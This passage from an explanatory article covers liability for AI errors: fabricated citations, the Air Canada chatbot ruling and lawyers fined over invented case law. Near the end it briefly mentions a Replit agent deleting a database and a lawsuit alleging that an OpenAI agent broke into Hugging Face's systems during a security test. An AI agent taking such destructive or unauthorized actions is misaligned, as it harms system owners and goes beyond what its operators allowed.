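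Better models don't immediately reduce failures in use. Maxim Topaz, a medical AI researcher quoted by UA.News, warns that invented references in scientific papers have increased since 2023, probably because more people use language models, including older ones. Researchers can also be slow to switch to newer models. *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (Turner, 2026) mentions an April 2026 paper that drew conclusions about generative AI in general from tests of GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

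### Who is responsible

Courts have not had to decide whether a chatbot lacked the right rule or had it and gave the wrong one, and the distinction made no difference in Moffatt's case against Air Canada. The airline argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate, and ordered it to pay Moffatt about 800 Canadian dollars.

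Judges have treated lawyers similarly. The Louisiana lawyer believed Claude's output was accurate, but the judge fined him $1,000, ordered him to take a three-hour course, and took no action against Anthropic. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a new court rule requiring filers to verify that the authorities they name exist. Lawyers who use specialist tools still need to check the output, since the same article cites error rates of 17% to 33% for legal research systems that look up documents before answering.

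This approach puts the duty on the person who could have caught the error, which is reasonable for a lawyer, who can look up a citation. It is harder on people who represent themselves, because they may not know that a chatbot can invent a judgment. They account for 60% of the American cases in LawDistrict's analysis. The approach also works badly for agents like Replit's, because checking an agent's work afterward can't stop it from deleting a database.

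Courts may yet place more of the burden on developers. The Pulse of NH reports that a nonprofit group has sued OpenAI over an agent that allegedly broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during a security test. OpenAI says the suit has no merit. OpenAI was running the agent itself, so a ruling against the company might not settle whether a developer is liable for what a model does when a customer runs it.
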